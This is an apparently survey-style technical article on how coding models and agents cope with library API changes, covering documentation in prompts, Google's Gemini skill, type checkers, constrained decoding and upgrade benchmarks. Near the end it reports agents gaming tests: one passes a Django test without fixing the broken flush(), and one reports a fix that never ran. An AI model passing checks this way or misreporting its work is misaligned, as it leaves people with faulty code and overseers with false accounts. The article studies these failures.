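A coding agent can also open documentation itself, through a web search or by reading files. Some tools filter what they find. For example, the LangChain repair system by Majdoub and colleagues drops outdated and irrelevant passages before the model writes any code.

This process can fail in three ways. The agent may not look anything up, the search may find the wrong page, or the model may ignore or misapply the right page.

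### Conflicts between the prompt and the weights

A model may ignore a documentation page because it contradicts the model's parametric knowledge (what the model produces from its weights alone). To create such conflicts, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, had a model solve a short Python exercise and noted which functions it used. They then repeated the exercise with a false statement in the prompt, such as a claim that Python had removed one of those functions, and checked whether the model still used it.

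In tests, Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all mostly kept using the function, though the two larger models followed the statement more often than the smallest. In some prompts, the statement also named a replacement with identical behaviour, but this did not help. Answers that followed the statement were less often correct, and the 8-billion-parameter model often used both functions in the same program.

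These results are weak evidence about real documentation. The statements were false and often implausible, so a careful programmer might have ignored them too. The models are also very small by 2026 standards.

A parallel test with factual questions suggests that a prompt is least likely to override what a model has learned best. The 8-billion-parameter model still gave the real capital city in 99% of cases when the prompt named a false one, but it kept its original answer in only 9% of cases when the prompt named a false Olympic champion. If code works the same way, the calls that appear most often in public code would be the hardest to override, but Bae and colleagues did not compare common and rare functions.

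They also trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, whether its answer would follow the prompt or the weights. Classifiers trained on the factual questions reached up to 80.65% accuracy on code, but in most layers they did little better than guessing. Changing the activations to push a model towards one source or the other worked in only 8% to 20% of the code exercises.

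### Library changes after the knowledge cutoff

In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 270 real changes to eight libraries, including NumPy, SciPy and JAX. They took the changes from the release notes of versions released after December 2023. The maintainers had deprecated or removed a function in 45 cases, modified one in 128 and added one in 97. Each model had to write a short program demonstrating each change. The prompt contained either a brief description of the change or that description plus the full documentation, with the signature, parameters and code examples.

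The researchers report two measures:

- **Adoption rate:** the share of answers that used the changed function at least partly as described. GPT-5 mini made this judgement and agreed with human reviewers on 91.4% of 1,000 answers.
- **Executable rate:** the share of the adopting answers that ran without an error in the right library version.

With the description alone, the average adoption rate was 74.64%, and the average executable rate, which counts only answers that used the change, was 42.55%. Full documentation raised them to 92.87% and 66.36%. Of all answers, about 34% both used the change and ran when the model had only the description, compared with about 58% when it had full documentation.

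The next table shows the executable rate for each type of change, averaged over the 11 models. For the last column, the models were also told to reason before writing the code and to check it afterwards.

| Type of change | Description only | With documentation | With documentation, reasoning and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated or removed function | 45.7% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| Modified function | 44.4% | 58.2% | 67.9% |
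| New function | 37.5% | 63.7% | 74.8% |
| Average | 42.6% | 66.4% | 73.9% |

Replacing a deprecated function was easiest, partly because many of the replacements were older functions that the models already knew. Modified functions were hardest. They usually keep their name while their parameters change, so the old way of calling them still looks right. For two models, documentation lowered the executable rate on modified functions, from 77.7% to 70.2% for GPT-4o mini and from 41.9% to 14.3% for CodeLlama 13B.

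In the self-check, the model had to confirm that the old function was gone, that the new call had all its required parameters, that no argument was invented and that the code was valid Python. If any check failed, the model had to write the program again. It reread its code but did not run it. Ashik and colleagues report a relative gain of 11.33% from reasoning and self-checking combined. The executable rate rose by 7.5 percentage points, of which reasoning before writing contributed less than two. They did not test the self-check without the reasoning step.

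Even with all this help, 976 of the 2,970 answers failed. Of these, 195 did not adopt the change and 781 adopted it but did not run. GPT-5 mini sorted them by cause.

| Group | Cause | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Change not adopted (195) | Ignored the described change | 42.1% |
| | Used only the old function | 16.4% |
| | Mixed old and new functions | 12.3% |
| Adopted but did not run (781) | Wrong parameters | 26.6% |
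| | Wrong assumption about what the function does or returns | 16% |
| | Error unrelated to the change, mostly syntax errors | 47.9% |

Ashik and colleagues attribute the failures to models falling back on memorised patterns. The table only partly supports this, because the two categories that clearly involve an old function make up 56 of the 976 failures. Some of the wrong parameters may also come from older versions, but the categories do not separate these from invented parameters.

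An answer could still work without using the change. In one case, the prompt described `numpy.unique_values`, which NumPy added in version 2.0, but GPT-4o mini called the older `np.unique`. Ashik and colleagues counted this as a failure because the task was to demonstrate the new function.

All 11 models were small or old. The researchers chose models with knowledge cutoffs before December 2023 so that the changes would be new to them. Ten were open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters. The eleventh, GPT-4o mini, did best, with an adoption rate of 98.6% and an executable rate of 76.6% when it had the documentation. Models from late 2026 are much stronger and would probably do better.

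### Which information helps most

Documentation usually combines several kinds of information. In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) supplied them separately to find out which ones models need. They compared library releases from before December 2023 with recent ones to find functions that were new or had a changed signature. GPT-5-mini wrote programming tasks that required these functions but did not name them.

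The researchers kept a task only if the tested model failed it three times without documentation and GPT-5-mini could solve it with documentation. Scores without documentation are therefore close to zero by design. The main test used Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 1,670 tasks covering 856 functions from 20 libraries. To pass, an answer had to run without an error and call the required function the same way as a reference solution. The researchers did not compare the program's final output, and the check could reject a valid alternative solution.

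| Information in the prompt | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Description of the function's behaviour | 3.2% |
| Function name | 20.4% |
| Function name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Usage examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| All of the above | 71.4% |

Descriptions are more useful than the 3.2% suggests. They did not include the function's name, so a model given only a description had to guess which function to call, and only 14% of its answers called the right one. When the prompt already gave the name and parameters, adding the description raised the score from 43.0% to 46.9%. Source code alone scored higher than a description alone, probably because a function's first line contains its name and parameters.

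Usage examples show the name and arguments in working code that the model can adapt. The test also favored them unfairly, because GPT-5-mini had seen the same examples when it wrote the tasks. When the researchers replaced them with newly written examples, the score fell from 67.8% to 61.0% on the 1,617 tasks that had both sets. With only names and parameters, the score on those tasks was 44.5%, so examples remained the most useful single kind of information.

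The pattern was different when the maintainers had altered an existing function.

| Information in the prompt | New functions | Altered functions |
|---|---|---|
| Name and parameters | 39.6% | 58.8% |
| Usage examples | 68.5% | 61.2% |
| Usage examples, name and parameters | 69.1% | 71.4% |

Adding the name and parameters to the examples made almost no difference for new functions but added 10 points for altered ones. On altered functions, the newly written examples alone did 8 points worse than names and parameters.

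In diffusers, a library for image generation, `get_2d_sincos_pos_embed_from_grid` used to take two arguments, `embed_dim` and `grid`. It now also accepts `output_type`, which determines whether the result is a NumPy array or a PyTorch tensor. An example that leaves out this argument looks just like code for the old version, but the function's parameter list shows that the argument exists.

With full information in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B passed 86.0% of the easy tasks but only 44.4% of the hard ones, which placed the call inside a longer program. On tasks shared by three sizes of the model, the score with full information rose from 71.6% at 7 billion parameters to 85.0% at 14 billion and 85.4% at 32 billion.

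Short documentation can work as well as long documentation. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) gave a small model a description containing five settings it needed, and a 38-word version worked as well as a 664-word one. They also found that a description of a project's own files raised the average share of tests passed from 0.08 to 0.71 when the agent could not see the code, but did not help when it could. An agent that can open the source code of an installed Python library may likewise gain less from the library's documentation, but Arman and Molybog did not test this.

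### When a search chooses the page

In the tests above, Liu and colleagues always supplied information about the right function. They then had a search tool choose five passages from the documentation of all candidate functions in the same field, such as data science. With all kinds of information available, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 71.4% in the earlier tests and 51.0% with the search tool.

About 13 of the 20 points lost came from searches that missed the right function. This happened in 23% of tasks, and the model passed only 1.9% of them. The other 7 points came from weaker results after successful searches. In those cases the model passed 65.3% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% when the researchers supplied the documentation directly.

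The second loss has at least two possible causes. The search tool cut long documentation into 512-word pieces, so the model sometimes received only part of what it needed. The other passages described similar functions, which may have misled the model. In the cloud-function tests by Jain and colleagues, irrelevant pages made calls to common functions worse.

### Agents that do not open the documentation

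Agents may not search for documentation even when they can. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 real coding sessions and found 3,033 cases in which an agent read, searched or edited documentation. 60.5% of these interactions involved instruction files for agents or the agent's own notes, and only 1.3% involved API references. Only 7.5% of the interactions followed a failure. The study covered only files inside the project, so it missed any documentation that agents read on the web, and the 1.3% may understate how often they consulted API references.

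An agent can get documentation from a project's `AGENTS.md` file or from a skill, which is a set of instructions. Every prompt includes the full text of `AGENTS.md` but only a short summary of the skill, so the agent has to open the skill to read the rest.

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* compared the two using new functions in Next.js, a JavaScript framework that Vercel makes.

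| Set-up | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Skill available | 53% |
| Skill available, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| Index of the documentation in `AGENTS.md` | 100% |

The skill did not help by default because the agent did not open it in 56% of cases. An explicit instruction increased its use to more than 95%, but the results depended on the wording. In one task, when told to open the skill before anything else, the agent wrote the right page but missed a necessary change to the project's settings. It made both changes when told to look at the project first. The index in `AGENTS.md` was 8 kilobytes and only listed where to find each documentation page, so the agent still had to open the pages.

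The company tested its own product on a small set of tasks. The published pass rates are consistent with 19 tasks, so each would account for about five percentage points. One or two tasks cannot explain the gap between 53% and 100%, but the test does not show that an index would solve every problem in another framework.

### Google's test of its own library

Google had a similar problem with its Python library for the Gemini models. It released `google-genai` in February 2025 to replace `google-generativeai`, but its models kept writing code for the old library:

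```python
import google.generativeai as genai   # old library
from google import genai              # new library
```

Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a transcript of a 2026 talk by Mark McDonald of Google DeepMind, describes a user asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for code to connect to Gemini. The code it wrote imported the old library and used a model that Google had already shut down, so the program failed on its first run.

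Google wrote a skill that lists the current models and libraries, gives a short program for each programming language and links to the documentation. About 100 tokens of the skill are always in the prompt, and the agent loads about 1,500 more when it opens the skill. According to skills.sh's *gemini-api-dev*, the file includes the instruction "These rules override your training data."

In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) tested the skill on 117 prompts that asked for Python or TypeScript code. They counted an answer as a failure if it used an old Gemini library, but they did not check whether the code worked. The table combines their results with figures from McDonald's talk.

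| Model | Without the skill | With the skill | With a shorter skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 28.2% | 96.6% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 6.8% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 5.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 52.1% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 17.1% | 17.1% |

The shorter version omitted links to two technical specifications of more than 80,000 tokens each. Agents had been opening these files, which filled their prompts with unnecessary detail. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained most from the change. The differences of two or three points for the newer models are too small to matter, since each test prompt accounts for almost a point.

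Schmid and McDonald attribute the older models' weaker results to weaker reasoning. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the largest and generally strongest of the three older models, did much worse than 2.5 Flash. Another possibility is that the older models opened the skill less often, as happened in Vercel's test. Google has not published how often each model opened it.

The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 70.9% without the skill and 93.2% with it. McDonald attributes the higher baseline score to a later knowledge cutoff and additional training on code for the new library.

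Google was testing its own skill on its own models and library, and McDonald called the method "scrappy". The company used the same 117 prompts to decide which links to remove, so the shorter skill may do slightly worse on new prompts. A later Google post, *Improve coding agents' performance with Gemini API Docs MCP and Agent Skills*, reports that agents with both the skills and a tool for searching the live documentation had a pass rate of 96.3% and used 63% fewer tokens per correct answer than with a plain prompt.

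A skill can also become outdated. Users have to update installed copies by hand, and an old copy may keep recommending a library or model that Google has since replaced. Next.js avoids this problem by including its documentation in the package, so it always matches the installed version.

### Why the results differ

| Test | Model | Information supplied | An answer succeeds if | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
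| Ashik and colleagues | 11 small or old models | Description and documentation of one change | It runs (answers that ignored the change are excluded) | 66.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Name, parameters, examples, description and source code | It runs and calls the function as the reference does | 71.4% |
| Schmid and McDonald | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Skill with links to documentation | It does not use an old library | 96.6% |

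Much of the gap comes from different definitions of success. Google's measure is closest to Ashik and colleagues' adoption rate, because neither requires the code to run. The older GPT-4o mini had an adoption rate of 98.6%, slightly above the 96.6% that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored in Google's test, but only 76.6% of GPT-4o mini's adopting answers ran. Google's result therefore shows that Gemini almost always chose the right library, but it doesn't measure how many of its programs worked.

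The tasks also differed. Google's skill covered one change, from the old library to the new one, which applied to all 117 prompts. Ashik and colleagues tested 270 separate changes, nearly half of them modifications that left the function's name or purpose much the same. Google's test was harder in another respect, because the agent had to open the skill to get the relevant information, while Ashik and colleagues put the documentation directly in the prompt.

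Model strength also matters, but none of the researchers ran the same model on all three tests, so its share of the gap is unknown. With the skill, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 96.6% on Google's test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 24.8%. Liu and colleagues found that doubling the size of the smallest Qwen model added 13 points.

A strong model can still score low when the test is strict and the search is poor. This happened in GitChameleon 2.0, which tested much stronger models than Ashik and colleagues did.

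## Finding the errors with type checkers, test runs and coding agents

Documentation in the prompt prevents some library errors, but the rest have to be found in the finished code. A type checker analyzes a program without running it, while a test runs the program on an example and checks the result. A coding agent can use both and then revise its code.

### How a type checker finds a wrong call

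The best-known type checkers for Python are Mypy, which Jukka Lehtosalo began in 2012, and Pyright, which Microsoft maintains. Both use annotations, notes in the code that state the type of a variable or parameter, as in `df: pd.DataFrame`. *Navigating the Python Type Jungle* (2025) describes Mypy as relying heavily on them. By default, Mypy doesn't check the body of a function without annotations, while Pyright checks it and infers as many types as it can.

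The documentation of Pyright divides the analysis into phases. For the faulty line `pd.concat(df, row)`, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Pyright parses the code. It splits the text into names, brackets and other symbols, and builds a tree that records how they belong together. In this case the tree contains a call to `pd.concat` with two arguments.
2. It binds names by listing what each part of the file defines. If no list contains `pd`, it reports an undefined name.
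3. It resolves imports by searching the project and the installed packages for the code behind `import pandas as pd`. If it finds nothing, it reports the import. It does not consult a registry, so it accepts a malicious package that someone has already installed.
4. It loads type descriptions, which contain the signatures of the library's functions. These come from annotations in the library or from a stub file, which lists signatures without the code. If a library has neither, Pyright infers what it can from the source code.
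5. It checks each call. It matches arguments to parameters by the same rules as the interpreter and also compares their types, which the interpreter does not do. The signature of `concat` allows one positional argument and the call passes two, so Pyright reports an error.

A type checker is only as accurate as its descriptions of library functions, and these must match the library version the program will run with. If a developer has pandas 1.5 installed, a type checker accepts `df.append`, but the program fails on a server with pandas 2.0.

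### Three checks of the pandas example

The function `add_total` is meant to add a row with the total price to a table. It uses `pd` without importing pandas, and it ends with `return df.append(row, ignore_index=True)`, which has failed since pandas 2.0.

Pyflakes checks the names in a file but doesn't load library definitions. It reports that `pd` is undefined when the import is missing, but once the import is added, it doesn't catch outdated pandas functions or wrong arguments to them.

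Pyright also reports `pd`, but not `df.append`. The parameter `df` has no annotation, so its type is unknown and Pyright accepts any method on it. Pyright infers the type of `row` because the function creates it with `pd.DataFrame`. Changing the first line to `def add_total(df: pd.DataFrame):` gives `df` a type as well.

Pyright needs a stub file for pandas to catch invalid attributes such as `df.append`. A program can read a column called `price` as `df.price`, so the pandas source code accepts any attribute name and looks for a matching column at run time. From the source alone, a type checker cannot tell that `df.append` is invalid.

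The table compares the tools on the faults in `add_total` and in the attempted repairs, under pandas 2.0 or later. The test calls the function with a pandas table of two items and checks the values and labels of the result.

| Fault | Pyflakes | Pyright | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pd` without its import | Reported | Reported | `NameError` |
| `df.append(row)`, no annotation for `df` | Missed | Missed | `AttributeError` |
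| `df.append(row)`, with annotation and stub file | Missed | Reported | `AttributeError` |
| `pd.concat(df, row)` | Missed | Reported | `TypeError` |
| `pd.concat([df, row])` without `ignore_index=True` | Missed | Missed | Wrong row labels |
| `pd.concat([df, row], ignore_index=True)` where `row` is a Series | Missed | Missed | Wrong table |

The test catches every fault, but only one per run, and it checks only the lines it executes. If `df.append` were in a branch that runs only for empty tables, a test with two items would still pass. Pyright checks every branch, so it can find a removed function that no test reaches.

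### How many library errors static analysis finds

Static analysis means examining code without running it. To test it, Miranda-Pena and colleagues had six models solve the problems in DS-1000, ODEX and BigCodeBench. They checked the answers with Mypy, Pyright and a grammar of library calls, and compared these tools with OpenAI's o3-mini, which they asked whether each program would run.

The models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, GPT-4 from 2023, and Claude 3, Gemma 2 2B and Granite 3B from 2024. Qwen3 8B, from 2025, is the newest. Their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the tools' limits depend less on which model wrote the code.

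The paper's headline claim is that 8.1% to 40% of responses use non-existent library features. This is hard to reconcile with its detailed results, where the range is 5.4% to 22.2% of all answers for the three open models. Those results also give 8.1% as a share of GPT-4's errors, not of its answers, so the headline range may partly be a percentage of failed programs.

The next table shows the share of the library errors that each tool flagged. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest share across the six models.

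| Tool | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| Mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| Grammar | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |
| o3-mini | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |

Pyright flagged 14% to 85% of library errors. The abstract gives a range of 16% to 70% for errors of all kinds, but Pyright flagged 82% of GPT-4's errors on ODEX.

Pyright also flagged many programs that ran without errors. On BigCodeBench, about 20 of every 100 GPT-4 programs stopped with an error. Pyright flagged roughly 12 of the 100, including only about 4 of the 20 that stopped. Some of the other 8 may have had a real fault on a line the tests did not reach, but a developer who checked every report would have spent much of the time on working code.

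False alarms can do more harm when a model acts on them. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) passed security warnings from a static analyser to three models as the models wrote Python code. When a warning contradicted the task, the models tended to follow it and break the program. The researchers recommend filtering out such warnings before the model sees them.

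### What static analysis cannot find

Miranda-Pena and colleagues then read 600 of the failed programs, 200 from each benchmark, and judged whether a better static tool could have found the error. Two people labelled a third of the programs and agreed well (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.79).

| Share of library errors | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Mypy or Pyright | 56.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
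| Flagged for the right reason | 37.6% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| Detectable in principle | 77.0% | 70.5% | 48.5% |

The gap between the first two rows means that the tools often flagged a faulty program for something other than its actual fault. On ODEX, this was true of almost four in five flagged programs. Detection rates that count any report on a failed program are therefore too high.

The last row is the estimated upper bound. To get closer to it, the tools would mainly have to track values through a program more precisely. In pandas, for example, `df[key]` is a Series if `key` is a string and a DataFrame if it is a list, and a method that works on one may not work on the other. Calls inside `lambda`, `map` or `apply` are also hard to follow. The estimate for ODEX is high partly because many of its faulty programs don't return a result, an error that is easy to detect and has little to do with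 libraries.

Some faults depend on the input data, so no tool that checks only the code can find them. A program may fail because a column mixes numbers and text, or because a filter removes every row. In other cases, the prompt does not specify the input type. Some BigCodeBench tasks mention a "dataset", and models wrote code for a pandas table when the test supplied a NumPy array.

In the samples from ODEX and BigCodeBench, unclear prompts caused more than a third of these failures, and mistakes in the tests caused others. Removing the questions with such problems hardly changed the detection results.

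Incomplete type descriptions are a more practical limit. NumPy's `random.choice` accepts only a one-dimensional list of options, but its type description does not record the number of dimensions, so neither Mypy nor Pyright reported an error when the code passed it a list of pairs. Type descriptions also do not record what a result means, so type checkers can miss errors caused by the change to `value_counts` in pandas 2.0, which left the call valid, or by swapping the two arguments of `precision_score`, which leaves their types correct.

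### Repairing the errors it finds

Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked o3-mini to repair the programs that had stopped with an error, giving it either the programs alone or the programs with a report from Mypy or Pyright. The table shows the share of programs that ran to the end and the share that passed their tests, for GPT-4 and the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B.

| Model and benchmark | Ran: before | Ran: o3-mini | Ran: o3-mini and Pyright | Passed: before | Passed: o3-mini | Passed: o3-mini and Pyright |
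|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, DS-1000 | 76.8% | 85.3% | 82.1% | 47.7% | 49.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4, ODEX | 57.0% | 67.5% | 68.1% | 35.2% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4, BigCodeBench | 79.6% | 82.6% | 80.4% | 46.0% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, DS-1000 | 47.2% | 77.9% | 57.8% | 5.9% | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ODEX | 49.4% | 69.4% | 56.1% | 23.5% | 34.6% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BigCodeBench | 50.6% | 77.5% | 61.7% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 13.9% |

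Repair got many more programs to run than to give correct results. On DS-1000, the share of Gemma's programs that ran rose by 31 percentage points, while the share that passed rose by less than 4. Removing the line that crashes often makes a program run without making it correct.

Pyright's reports did not help o3-mini overall. The model did better without them in five of the six rows, perhaps because Pyright missed many of the faults or pointed to the wrong line.

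After repair, library errors often made up the same or a larger share of the remaining errors, and the paper concludes from this that they are hard to repair. For Gemma on ODEX, their share rose from 23.8% to 51.0%. But the share can rise simply because other errors are easier to fix, and on DS-1000 it fell for all six models.

### Blocking invalid calls during generation

Constrained decoding, the method that PackMonitor applies to package names and MARIN to a project's own functions, tries to prevent the errors by blocking every token that would break a rule. Miranda-Pena and colleagues extended it to whole library calls, including their parameters, with a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are allowed:

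1. A script reads the documentation of every function in a library through Python's `inspect` module and records its name and parameters.
2. Another script turns each function into a rule that allows for optional and repeated arguments.
3. While the model writes, the grammar accepts any text until the model produces `import` or a library's name or alias followed by a dot, such as `np.`.
4. From that point, the model can only choose tokens that fit one of the rules.

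The grammar catches few errors because it recognises a call only by the library's name or alias. In `add_total`, it could check `pd.concat` but not `df.append`, since it cannot record that `df` is a pandas table. It also missed an invented parameter in `CountVectorizer(stop_words='english', punctuation_pattern=...)`, because the program had imported the class by name. Miranda-Pena and colleagues estimate that an ideal version could catch at most 18.0% of the library errors on DS-1000, 10.5% on ODEX and 7.0% on BigCodeBench.

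With three open models, the share of answers with a library error fell in six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, for example from 22.2% to 18.1% for Gemma on BigCodeBench, and rose in the other three. Pass@1 also fell in six of the nine. Qwen3 8B, the strongest of the three models, did worse on every benchmark, and its score on DS-1000 dropped from 34.2% to 29.9%. The average time per answer rose from 22 to 35 seconds.

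One example shows why valid calls did not lead to more correct programs. The task was to draw a stem plot, a chart of vertical or horizontal lines, with Matplotlib, and the lines had to be horizontal. Without the grammar, the model passed `use_line_collection=True`, an argument that older versions of Matplotlib accepted and newer ones reject. With the grammar, it chose parameters that exist, but the lines were still not horizontal.

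Constrained decoding can push a model from an almost right answer to a wrong one. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening in a program that needs the rank of a matrix under PyTorch 2.0. The model's first choice was the old name `torch.matrix_rank`, which no longer works, and its second was the correct name, `torch.linalg.matrix_rank`.

| Function | Probability without constraint | Probability with constraint |
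|---|---|---|
| `torch.matrix_rank` (removed) | 57.44% | 0% |
| `torch.linalg.matrix_rank` (correct) | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `torch.matrix_power` (wrong function) | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The software checks one token at a time. It allows the token `matrix`, because `matrix_power` and `matrix_exp` are valid names, and the model picks it with a probability of 60%. After `matrix_`, the model gives `rank` a probability of 99.59%, but the software blocks `rank`. The model can't go back and choose `linalg`, so it usually continues with `power`, even though it gave `power` a very low probability.

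AdapTrack solves this by backtracking. When the software blocks `rank`, AdapTrack recalculates the probability of starting with `matrix`, counting only valid names. The probability drops from 60.46% to 0.55%, so AdapTrack almost always discards `matrix` and lets the model choose again, usually `linalg`. On tasks with old TensorFlow functions taken from real GitHub code, AdapTrack improved on ordinary constrained decoding by up to 38.93% in relative terms. On HumanEval, where few problems need a library, the largest gain was 7.84%.

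AdapTrack worked in the example because the model already gave the right name a high probability. It cannot supply a function that the model has never seen. Like the grammar, it needs control over token selection.

### Exceptions that agents see

An agent that runs its code finds many library errors without a type checker. Chen, Ma and Jiang (2025) examined 3,977 runs in *Beyond Final Code*, in which eight coding agents tried to fix 500 problems reported in Python projects on GitHub. They counted the exceptions that occurred in these runs and checked how often the same error message recurred within a task.

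| Exception | Times it appeared | Share of distinct errors that came back |
|---|---|---|
| `ModuleNotFoundError` | 1,053 | 14.0% |
| `TypeError` | 992 | 18.1% |
| `AttributeError` | 841 | 13.8% |
| `ImportError` | 462 | 18.4% |
| `NameError` | 256 | 15.9% |
| `SyntaxError` | 163 | 34.4% |

Fewer than one in five of the errors typical of library use came back, compared with 58% of one type of database error in Django, a web framework. The agents date from late 2024 and January 2025, so current ones probably recover more often.

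The counts do not measure how often the agents wrote faulty code. An agent usually starts by reproducing the reported problem, which may raise an exception, and a `ModuleNotFoundError` can mean that the test machine lacks a package.

Agents that met at least one error solved 54.6% of their tasks, about the same as the 54.4% for agents that met none. But the rate fell to 22.6% for agents that met more than 20. Hard tasks probably cause both more errors and more failures, so the errors may not be the reason for the drop. Most of the unsuccessful patches still raised an exception in the project's tests, which suggests that the agents finished without running those tests or ignored the results.

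Coding agents repair missing names more easily than outdated calls. *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* (2026) reports a test in which models, including GPT-5.2, repeatedly ran old notebooks and fixed the errors. At the start, `NameError` was the most common exception, with 51,772 cases, followed by `AttributeError` with 19,923. Most of the `NameError`s disappeared in the early rounds. The 3,265 remaining `AttributeError`s were then the largest group, because a change in a library often requires several edits.

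Feedback from running code may also explain why agents did better in Python than in other languages on the diagnostic tasks of *APEX-SWE* (2026). On average, models solved 27.3% of the Python tasks and about 10% of the Java ones. *APEX-SWE* attributes the better Python results to the fact that Python will run imperfect code, so an agent can read the error and try again. However, the tasks differed between languages, and only 25 were in Python.

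### Faults that agents do not see

A deprecated function still works, so the agent's test passes. In pandas 1.5, `df.append` prints a `FutureWarning`, which an agent may overlook in a long output. Python's `-W error` option turns warnings into exceptions, so the program stops at the deprecated call. The program can also stop at warnings from other libraries, which the agent cannot fix.

Some old calls produce no warning. Tornado's `get_secure_cookie` is an alias for the new function, so neither a test nor the option `-W error` will reveal it. A type checker can report a deprecated function if the library's maintainers marked it with the `@deprecated` decorator, which Python has included since version 3.13. An old call that gives the right result is harmless until someone upgrades the library, which may happen long after the agent has finished.

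Tests also miss errors in code they don't run, such as a branch that handles a lost connection. Writing more tests helps, but an agent that is wrong about what a function does may write the same mistake into its test.

Even a test that runs the right code can pass for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a Django task in which a wrapper around an output stream had a `flush()` method that did nothing, and the fix was to make it flush the stream. A Qwen model left `flush()` unchanged and instead made every `write()` flush the stream. The project's test wrote some text, called `flush()`, wrote again and then checked whether anything had flushed the stream. It passed because the writes had.

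The patch also made the wrapper raise an exception for output objects that have a `write` method but no `flush` method. The old wrapper had handled these objects.

In another Django task, an agent based on the model Devstral edited a function to use a name it had not imported. The test program called that function when it started, so it crashed before it reached either of the two tests the agent had asked for. The agent still reported that it had fixed the problem. Pyflakes would have found the undefined name without running the code.

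Both agents used small open models, and Gao chose the cases to study how such errors arise rather than how often they occur. Agents with stronger models may make these mistakes less often.

### Libraries in agents' pull requests

Pull requests, in which a contributor asks a project to accept a set of changes, provide evidence from everyday use. Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, analysed 26,760 pull requests by Claude Code, Cursor, Devin, Copilot and Codex in four programming languages, all from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars.

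| Measure | All four languages | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that import a library | 29.5% | 37.8% |
| Pull requests that add a dependency | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| New dependencies that state a version | 75.0% | 82.5% |

A dependency is a package that a project requires, and stating its version protects the project from later changes to the package. Twist and Zhang contrast the 75.0% with an earlier finding that language models mention versions in about 9% of conversations about libraries. They acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable. Unlike a conversation, a requirements file usually has a place for a version.

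The study doesn't show whether the agents used the libraries correctly. Twist and Zhang searched the changed lines for import statements without running the code, so their method counts imports with wrong paths and misses forgotten imports. They also didn't check whether the stated versions exist or suit the code. The paper's examples of dependency lines include `numpy==2.79`, a version of NumPy that has never existed.

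Whether a project accepted a pull request is weak evidence of its quality, but it is the only judgement in the data. Twist and Zhang report that pull requests that imported libraries had an acceptance rate 6% to 11% below the average for all pull requests, including those with imports. The gap between Python pull requests that added imports and those that added none is 18 points (65.0% against 82.8%). Pull requests with new imports may be accepted less often because they are larger and harder to review.

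The finding that agents rarely add dependencies also depends on how additions are counted. Twist and Zhang found 2,128 new dependencies. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) counted 53,277 dependency changes by agents in a slightly larger part of the same dataset, and 45% of the changes it classified were additions. It also found agents introduced versions with known security holes more often than people did.

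### Upgrading packages

*SWE-CHAIN* (2026) uses upgrades to test whether agents can deal with many API changes at once, from the side of a library's maintainers. Agents had to upgrade a Python package one release at a time, for example taking Flask from version 2.0.0 to 2.3.3 in 17 steps. Each step started from the code the agent had produced in the previous one, so its mistakes accumulated. The benchmark has 12 such chains from nine packages, with 155 steps and 1,660 requirements in total.

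The agents received a description of each change but no access to the web, to package installation or to the project's tests. Hidden tests then measured two things. The resolving rate is the share of the tests for the new behaviour that pass. Precision compares those successes with the damage, meaning the tests that passed before the step and now fail. Suppose a step has 10 new tests, the agent makes 6 of them pass and breaks 2 old ones:

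- Resolving rate = 6 / 10 = 60%
- Precision = 6 / (6 + 2) = 75%
- F1, which combines the two = 2 × 6 / (2 × 6 + 2 + 4) = 67%

If a test file imports a missing function, it stops at that line and all its tests fail, including those that don't use the function. The benchmark therefore replaces the missing function with a placeholder so that the other tests can run. If import errors or other crashes still occur, the agent gets an error report and one attempt to fix them.

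| Model | Before fix: resolving | Before fix: precision | After fix: resolving | After fix: precision | After fix: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.3% | 67.4% | 60.8% | 80.6% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.2% | 72.0% | 57.5% | 80.1% | 64.8% |
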